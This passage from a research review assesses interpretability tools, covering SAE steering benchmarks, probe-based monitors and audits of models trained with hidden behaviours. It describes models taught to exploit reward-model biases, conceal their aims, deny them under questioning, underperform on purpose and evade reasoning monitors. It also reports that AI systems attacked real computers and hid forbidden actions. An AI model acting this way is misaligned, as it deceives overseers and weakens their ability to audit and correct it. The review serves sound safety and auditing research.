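Researchers also hoped to use SAEs for steering, because a feature with a clear label might offer a direct way to control that concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can detect a concept in a model's activations and whether it can steer the model to include that concept in its answers. Language models write the examples. They respond to each instruction once normally and once with the concept included, even if the second response is not fully coherent. The prompt for the second response discourages copying words from the concept's definition, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by matching words.

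Steering can be too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. *AxBench* therefore has a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (*c*), follows the instruction (*i*) and reads fluently (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*). It is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that ignores the instruction scores zero even if it mentions the concept repeatedly.

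Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). For detection, one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, then measures how far a new activation lies in that direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

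In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They kept the benchmark but chose and labelled the SAE features differently, using a pipeline that learns from labelled examples. With those features, steering with SAEs worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

The change of labels matters because the original test relied on feature descriptions written by language models. If a description is wrong, steering with that feature will fail even if another feature in the dictionary would have worked. Kantamneni and colleagues found, for example, a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". *AxBench* had therefore tested the SAEs and their labels together, and the reply suggests that the labels caused much of the poor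 performance. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features chosen using only the interpretability-based parts of their pipeline had a surprisingly strong causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

This strengthens the case that SAEs contain usable directions, but it gives developers little reason to steer with them. The main attraction of SAEs was that they needed no labelled examples. A developer who has labelled examples can use them for fine-tuning, or to compute the difference between two averages, without training an SAE. An SAE that matched LoRA would also still do worse than prompting, which beat fine-tuning in the original benchmark. Prompting has limits, for instance when the aim is to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. But according to Nanda and colleagues, when Anthropic's researchers worked on this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs didn't beat a steering direction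 from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

### How well the usual metrics predicted these results

Before these comparisons, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving that trade-off and now think this work slowed them down. Perfect reconstruction would have been remarkable, but nobody knew how a somewhat smaller error would affect anything they wanted to do.

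Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether the improvements on the metric carried over to practical tasks. They compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread in the data. Eight designs are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

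Sparsity was also a poor guide to practical performance. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs that activated more features at a time, although SAEs that activate fewer are supposed to be easier to interpret. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly report that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, which contradicts an earlier study.

When the DeepMind team trained its SAEs further on chat data, some versions became better at detecting harmful intent while their explanation scores fell. The team also describes how an SAE could get a high average score without explaining anything. Suppose that 3,584 features, one for each number in a Gemma activation, reproduce the activation without being interpretable, and that the rest of the SAE's 131,072 features respond only to particular pairs of words. About 97% of the features would then have accurate labels, even though the other 3%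 did nearly all of the reconstruction. Weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active exposes the problem, and the team recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted averages.

Task scores are also proxies for usefulness, though closer ones than these metrics. Kantamneni and colleagues describe probing as such a proxy, and point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

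### Cost

A tool can also be useful by doing the same job with less computation. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B takes 3,584 multiplications per token once the model has computed the activation. A separate language model with nine billion parameters takes about nine billion, or 2.5 million times as many, to read the same token. Running a whole SAE with 131,072 features takes about 470 million.

McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language-model monitors at recognising high-stakes conversations, which might lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on more realistic data from other sources. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. The DeepMind team was surprised by how well the ordinary probe detected harmful intent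 in its own earlier experiment, and expects probes to have many uses as monitors that need little computation.

Probes can also reduce the cost of a better monitor, such as a language model. If a probe flags 1% of conversations and the language model reads only those, the cost of running the language model falls by 99%. However, the combination misses more bad conversations. If the probe catches 90% of them and the language model recognises 90% of those it receives, together they catch 81%, compared with 90% for the language model alone. A fair comparison has to hold the budget fixed, and the developer could spend the savings on a much stronger language model for the second step. Only someone with access to the activations can make these savings, which usually means the developer or a company that runs an open model.

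SAEs also require more computation, mainly for training. The SAE probes in DeepMind's test used between one and 50 features. A monitor can compute each feature on its own, with about as much computation as one linear probe, so the SAE probes would also take little computation to run. But the SAE has to be trained first, which takes a lot of computation, so an SAE probe that only tied with the ordinary probe would still have been the worse choice for a monitor.

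### What a failed task shows

The DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority because of the negative results, but people disagree about how much those results prove. Marks argues that the experiment on harmful requests tested a narrow hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into human concepts, a sparse probe might be no better than an ordinary one. On this view, the result is evidence against interpretability in general on that kind of task, where there was little reason to expect it to help, and only weak evidence about SAEs in particular.

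Another participant in the same discussion suggested that the benchmark's labels may reflect a slightly different concept of harmful intent from the one the model represents. This would put the SAE at a disadvantage, because an ordinary probe learns the benchmark's concept directly, while an SAE, if it works, finds the model's. A fairer test of the SAE would be to use it to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

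Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision was based on several failed tasks, the known defects of SAEs, and how contrived most of the successes were. Developers also need to detect harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with SAEs that performed almost as well as ordinary probes, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

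Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The experiment is direct evidence for a developer who wants to detect harmful requests, since it doesn't matter to them whose concept the probe has learned. It is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a model represents harm. Marks's objection is also weakened by a test close to the one Marks considers fair, in which a person uses the features' labels to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of their shifted datasets, with a language model in place of the person. Removing the features that looked irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, recovering only a small part of what the probes had lost.

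The two sides also disagree about what a linear probe's success shows. Marks treats a probe as an ordinary baseline unless researchers make use of the direction it finds, so a probe outperforming a more complicated method counts against interpretability. If anything that reads activations counts as an interpretability tool, the same result shows a simple interpretability tool outperforming a complicated one. A developer can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone who cites these studies as evidence for or against the field.

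Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from problems where no available data can isolate the unwanted process. For example, a model that tells people what they already believe and one that tells them what it has concluded will give the same answers whenever the people are right, and researchers may be unable to collect enough cases where the two differ. SHIFT addressed a small version of this problem. A reader of the exchange doubted that it would arise often in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. For some behaviours, though, suitable data may be impossible to create. Nanda and colleagues consider evaluation awareness an example, because a model that can tell when another model wrote a text will recognise most low-effort test scenarios as tests.

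### The dispute over practical tests as a standard

Nanda and colleagues want researchers to judge most interpretability work by its results on practical tasks. They say a project should have a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safe development of advanced AI, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models. Success on the proxy task should convince the researchers that they are closer to the goal. They advise trying prompting, simple probes and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate, and inventing new methods only when those fail.

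Orgad and colleagues set out similar criteria in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Researchers should carry out the action they propose and show its effect, preferably on large models and real data. The method should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, still work when the setting or random seed changes, and leave the model's other abilities intact. If a method produces explanations, its intended audience should find them useful. The comparisons above mostly test whether a method beats baselines. *AxBench* partly checks for side effects by rating fluency and how well the output follows the instruction, but a steered model could lose other abilities without either rating falling.

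One objection to this standard is that researchers will focus on the score and neglect understanding the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post responding to Nanda and colleagues, tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric" and argues that trying to do both goes wrong.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a method can do well on a task without serving the goal behind it. In their example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend constantly looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and changing the task when they do. This advice depends on someone noticing the divergence, and the results on deception probes in new settings suggest that researchers often notice only after testing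 on many different datasets.

They also argue that practical tasks can contribute to understanding, since a task can consist of making a risky prediction and checking it. In one project they supervised, researchers suspected that training a model to reason at length mostly teaches it when to use abilities it already has, such as backtracking after a mistake. If so, the model from before that training should improve considerably when told when to backtrack. The researchers let the earlier model write the answers and used the trained one only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance. The hybrid has no practical use, but it tested a prediction that could have failed, and most feature labels are not tested in this way.

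The case for basic research is harder to answer with examples like this. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo argues that nobody can identify the uses of the most important discoveries in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years would have discouraged them. Rohin Shah, one of Nanda's colleagues at DeepMind, replied that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that these can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

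Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a recent example of the kind of work Ngo has in mind. Researchers built SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts; one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence. In the image model that much of it came from, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, raised the share to 99–100%. If language models turn out to be similar, researchers could study neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. Comparing SAEs with probes on a benchmark would never have led researchers to this idea. But Cammarata offers it as a working hypothesis, and the evidence for it depends on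 judging which neurons are "easy to interpret", the kind of judgement that misled people about SAEs.

Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should follow its curiosity, though they say their own team disagrees about how much. They think scientists already drift towards the questions they find most satisfying, so an additional researcher will usually do more good on practical problems. For exploratory work, they suggest setting a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm any findings. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response to the debate, also argues that each side has an important point, and credits the pragmatic side with seeing that research has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

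The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because hardly anyone defends basic research by claiming that its methods are already useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a field with a growing number of success stories, to which outsiders still respond with anything from scepticism to dismissal. Researchers can invite that response when they defend a long-term project by claiming it is useful now. Practical tests are the right way to check such claims, but they are a poor way to decide whether a line of research will matter in ten years, although repeated failures do weaken the case for it.

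### Anthropic's change of agenda

Anthropic's interpretability team was slower to adopt practical tasks as a guide. According to Nanda and colleagues, Jack Lindsey, who announced the team's new priorities in December 2026, finds such tasks useful as a final check but unhelpful during the research. His team prefers to experiment freely with a puzzling behaviour and look for a task afterwards. For instance, when the team steered a model to reduce its evaluation awareness, picking the steering direction that produced the most misconduct would have been a mistake, because the researchers wanted to find out how much misconduct would occur.

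Lindsey justifies the new priorities more by what Anthropic now needs than by disappointing benchmarks. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The company has to work out why and explain it to the public, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The company also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its monitors.

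Lindsey's other reason is that one of the strongest baselines for most safety tasks may be getting weaker. That baseline is reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

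A white-box tool could become more useful than the baseline without improving, if the baseline gets worse. One participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results gave this as a reason to continue with interpretability, since black-box methods that can explain most of a model's behaviour today may not be able to later. For the same reason, these comparisons can go out of date. The studies of SAE probes used models from 2024 and mostly compared SAEs with other ways of reading activations, and it is unknown how either performs on newer models. For a monitor that has to compete with reading the model's reasoning, developers would need to rerun the comparison on each new model, because both the tool and the baseline may have changed.

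## Audits of models with planted behaviours

A tool can beat simpler methods on a benchmark and still not help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. To test whether a tool does help, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give investigators different tools, and count how many find the behaviour. A model trained this way is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

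Audits of models with planted behaviours are the closest interpretability research has come to a controlled trial of its usefulness, because the researchers know which behaviour was planted and the groups being compared differ only in their tools. However, finding a flaw is only an intermediate outcome.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes such an experiment with human investigators. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

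The trained model also exploited biases that the researchers had held back from training. The only link between these behaviours is the idea that reward models rate them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three teams could examine a sample of the training data, and only those three succeeded.

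The successful teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality, wrote parts of its responses for it and looked at SAE features. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the biases. A team that had found those documents could read the full list of biases or ask the model for it.

One researcher on the best-performing team found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. The organisers then put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the documents just as effectively. The search worked because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving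 in unintended ways. The SAE result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

The SAE did better than search on a harder query. Searching the training data with a chocolate omelette recipe returns only other recipes. But the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases, and turning those features on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. However, the people who demonstrated this already knew what behaviour had been planted.

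The game provides little evidence about which tools help. Even if access to the data made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and says that the work does not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. The organisers also could not repeat the game with the same people.

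### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent as the investigator. The agent starts each investigation with no memory of the last, so audits can be repeated. The benchmark includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

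To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 made-up documents that described it. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker version of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger version, KTO, also penalised confessions. In the blog post announcing the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO cut the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

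The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran each configuration 896 times, 16 times on each model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. (The blog post gives an earlier figure of about 37%.) The three best tools were all black-box:

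| Tool added to chat | What the target model does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continues raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continues an answer whose first words the investigator has chosen | 51.6% |

These figures are for "scaffolded" versions, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three techniques did no better than chat, at about 35%.

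The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer directly into the words they would produce as output. They helped mainly on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On these models, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool, but it reached 86.6% with scaffolded text completion. White-box tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

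That last result is surprising, because the concealment training only targeted what the models said. In comments on *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong, one reader had expected the training to hurt black-box tools much more than white-box ones, and said the result meaningfully lowered their confidence in this use of interpretability. Another agreed about the current tools but thought much better white-box methods probably exist.

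A possible explanation is that the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 generic investigative questions. If a model learns to answer such questions innocently, its activations may no longer represent the behaviour while it answers them, even though the behaviour returns when the right topic comes up. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* reports a small test that fits this explanation. With one way of choosing tokens, the NLA scored 0.40 on single replies from models without concealment training and 0.00 after KTO. In longer conversations that gave the behaviour a chance to appear, the score fell less, from 0.18 to 0.08. This evidence is weak because the test had five runs per model and used a classifier that was given the list of possible behaviours.

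*AuditBench* measures something close to sensitivity but not specificity. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. Adding some models without planted behaviours would be a simple improvement. An agent can also make nine wrong guesses along with a correct one, and in a real audit someone would have to check all ten.

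The number of runs also makes the results look more precise than they are, because runs on the same model tend to agree. The default agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but almost never found some other behaviours. If half of the variation comes from differences between models, 896 runs give about as much information as 105 independent ones. Comparisons between tools are more precise than that, since every tool was tested on the same models, but small differences are still not a good reason to choose one tool over another.

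### The case of the SAE that helped

The researchers present one case in which an SAE helped the agent find a behaviour it usually missed. A caption in the blog post attributes this result to the model that praises Anthropic researchers, but the post's text and the paper attribute it to the model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the opposition to regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed its bias. No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers, whereas scaffolded user sampling revealed that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

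With a useless tool, successes would rise from one to eight less than 1% of the time on any one model, so luck would produce fewer than one such case on average across all 56 models. The SAE's success was probably real, and the features it found were relevant. But this was a chosen example, and in the full results SAEs helped little on any type of target. Even on this model, activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs and two black-box tools in 15.

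### The tool-to-agent gap

During development, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the agent, by running them on a model and asking a language model whether the output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used the tool. With this plain version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. The agent also used prefilling poorly, choosing opening words that the target would probably have used anyway.

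Other tools distracted the agent. One gave it summaries from Petri, an automated system that holds many probing conversations with a model. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Overall, agents with the summaries succeeded in 30.9% of runs, less than with chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success even more, to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

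The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but missed what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the specific tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The connection is easy to see once someone suggests cheating on tests, but the agent had to think of that possibility among many others. Agents misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

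The gap is a good reason to test tools with their users, but its size depends on the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. A stronger agent might call tools more often, ignore more of the noise and come up with better hypotheses, but it would also get more out of chat alone, so white-box tools might not catch up.

### Later tools on the same benchmark

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter, a small set of added weights, that made each copy describe its own planted behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model derived from Llama and ask that model what it has learned. The auditor needs access to the model's weights but doesn't have to interpret its activations.

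On *AuditBench*, agents with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead over black-box tools may be smaller, because the current version of the *AuditBench* paper reports 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

Two other tests show the adapter's limits. With the adapter, a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the reward-seeking that explained them. The second test used models from a different 2025 auditing game. These models deliberately underperformed, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses mentioned some form of underperforming, but so did 15.8% of responses from other misaligned models, so one such response only about doubles the odds that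 a model is underperforming. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that the adapters' success ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model was fine-tuned.

Another approach is to compare a fine-tuned model with the original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a white-box method that isolates the dominant direction in the difference between the two models' weights. It did much better than earlier methods on *AuditBench* models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations. A black-box method that compared the two models' output probabilities performed just as well. The original benchmark showed the same pattern.

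### Pando and the elicitation confounder

A white-box tool may seem to uncover something about a model that the auditor could have learned by asking it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder and present a benchmark that controls how much a model's explanations reveal. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Each decision involves ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. In one scenario about AI oversight, a model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

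A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decisions. Another third learned to give a confident but false reason based on facts that the rule ignores, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. For each model, an agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers. In most conditions, it also saw the output of one tool on those inputs. One language model inferred a rule from this information, and another used the rule to predict the audited model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often these predictions were correct.

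| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching and plain gradients, which both estimate how much each fact influenced the decision, helped whether or not the model's output included an explanation. The SAE and circuit-tracing tools did not reliably help in any condition.

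The middle column shows how the confounder could mislead a researcher. Someone who compared relevance patching on these models only with the ten examples alone would find a gain of 6.4 points. But having the model complete the phrase "yes, because" would have gained 8.8 points without access to its internals. White-box access is worth having here only when the model's explanations are missing or false, and an auditor may not know beforehand whether they are.

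Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The quantity under the root is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, for someone who already has the rest of the information. It is measured here in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

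The proof starts from η, the probability of a "yes" given what the predictor knows. The best strategy is to guess the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. Seeing the tool's output changes η, and average accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits the average change to the square root of half the information the output adds about the answer.

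For a gain of five percentage points, the bound requires √(*I*/2) ≥ 0.05, so the tool must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. This is less than 1% of the information in a coin toss, so the requirement is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a gain. For example, if the predictor thinks a "yes" is 75% likely, and the tool moves this to 65% or 85% with equal probability, the tool has supplied about 0.027 nats. The best guess is still "yes", so accuracy doesn't change. The bound is most informative at zero, because a tool that adds no information beyond the examples and the explanation cannot help an ideal predictor.

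Real agents predict imperfectly, so a tool can help them without supplying new information. In *Pando*, a simple program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and had them vote, reaching 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It had no white-box access or explanations, but scored 2.1 to 3.5 points higher than the language models with the same examples. In the condition with false explanations, it almost equalled relevance patching. The program had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model couldn't do. But its results show that a gain of a few points doesn't prove that a tool has extracted useful information from inside a model.

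There is better evidence that relevance patching did. In the models without explanation training, agents using it had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false positives) of 78.4 for identifying which facts the rule depended on, compared with 68.0 for agents using the tree search and 61.6 for agents given only the examples. For the car models, whether the rule used a fact explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after accounting for which fact it was and what value it had. For the logit lens it explained only 2%, while the identity of the fact explained 47%. The logit lens's scores mostly reflected which facts the input mentioned, such as a car's colour, whether or not those facts affected the decision.

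### The hidden motive and NLAs

The most favourable result for a white-box tool comes from a new version of the 2025 auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same kind of target, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits reward-model biases. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the agent had to discover that the target knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models, and finding the behaviours alone was not enough.

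The researchers varied which tools the agent had, choosing from conversation with the target, SAEs, NLAs and a search over the training data. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, agents with NLAs found the target's motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without NLAs found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

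In the 2025 game, the only team without access to the training data had failed, and agents in earlier work had succeeded with an SAE only when it was trained on data that included the made-up documents. Here the researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text. The SAE found features for individual behaviours, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

The result depends on what the agents without NLAs could use. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the made-up documents, search did well on its own and NLAs added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those limited to the pretraining data, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. NLAs helped these agents, but a suggestion to look at the pretraining data would have helped too. The comparison also left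 out the scaffolded prompting tools that did best on *AuditBench*.

The researchers knew something that an auditor would not. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who picked that layer would probably have missed the motive.

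It is also unclear how much of the NLA's output came from the activations. The researchers started its training from a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the made-up documents. The NLA may have worked partly as a copy of the target that no longer concealed this knowledge. That would still be useful to an auditor, but it would make NLAs more like introspection adapters than like tools for measuring activations. Running the NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help to show whether its output came from the activations or from its own weights.

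The grading could also have introduced bias. The researchers added a clause to the earlier rubric that credits evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but mostly benefits agents with tools like NLAs. Two researchers graded 22 reports and adjusted the rubric until the automated grader agreed with them, so they had no separate reports for testing the final rubric.

A success rate of 13% can still be useful, because agents can repeat an audit many times. Ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once, compared with at most 26% for agents without NLAs. Somebody would then have to recognise the right report among ten, most of them wrong, and the study doesn't measure how easy that would be.

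### Why the three studies give different answers

On *AuditBench* the white-box tools did worse than good prompting, in *Pando*, some did better, and in the NLA test one found what other tools almost never did. The experiments differ in too many ways for these results to conflict:

| | *AuditBench* | *Pando* | NLA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 56 models with 14 behaviours | 720 small models with yes-or-no rules | One model with a motive behind many behaviours |
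| Access to the target | Open-ended conversation | Ten fixed examples | Open-ended conversation, with training data in some conditions |
| Best white-box tools | Activation oracles and one kind of steering | Relevance patching | NLAs |
| Strongest comparator | Scaffolded prompting | The model's own explanation | Searching the pretraining data |

The amount of black-box access probably explains much of the difference between *AuditBench* and *Pando*. An *AuditBench* agent can keep asking questions until a behaviour appears, while a *Pando* agent has to work with ten examples. Relevance patching's advantage in *Pando* grew to about ten points with only three examples and shrank with more. A white-box tool is therefore most likely to help when queries are scarce or a behaviour rarely appears.

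The goal also differs, because a motive can't be seen in any single answer, whereas most *AuditBench* behaviours are visible to anyone who asks the right question. NLAs helped agents connect behaviours to a cause, but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. Explaining behaviours is a more promising use of interpretability than finding them, which can also be done by prompting, though the evidence for this comes from one model.

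SAEs are the only tool that appears in all three studies, and they did not reliably help in any of them. This shared result is stronger evidence than any one benchmark could provide, because the studies had such different targets, investigators and measures of success.

### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

All of these results come from models with behaviours that researchers planted. Brief training on one subject may leave unusually clear traces in a model. Minder and colleagues found that the average difference in activations between such a model and the original often reveals what the training was about, even when the models are processing unrelated text. An audit tool that relies on these traces could do well on a benchmark but miss a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training.

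In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. *AuditBench* lacks this control, so some of its targets may be easier to audit because they show their behaviour more often.

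The tools' success varied widely even among models that behaved alike. The most realistic training method added the quirk to data from a stage of the model's original training, instead of training on it afterwards. Activation oracles identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the training methods. When fresh models learned the quirk from the answers of a model that already had it, the oracles averaged 16.3%. The order of the training data made little difference, so the variation was not just noise. The training method that produced the hardest targets varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

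These models have only about a billion parameters, and a planted liking for Italian food is very different from a plan to deceive. But the study gives reason to doubt that a success rate from one training method is a good estimate for real models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many versions of the same behaviour.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should check that the model shows the behaviour, that it has kept its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still look like those of the original. They tested 80 *Pando* models from the group without explanation training. The models' score for ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their score for natural-looking reasoning to 46.7%. When asked to explain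 a decision, one model gave no reason, because its training had taught it to answer only yes or no. In that group, asking the model for its reasons was therefore a weaker alternative to white-box tools than it would be with an intact model.

The researchers retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. This restored much of what the models had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most, so its poor result in *Pando* may be partly due to the damage. Similarly, across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

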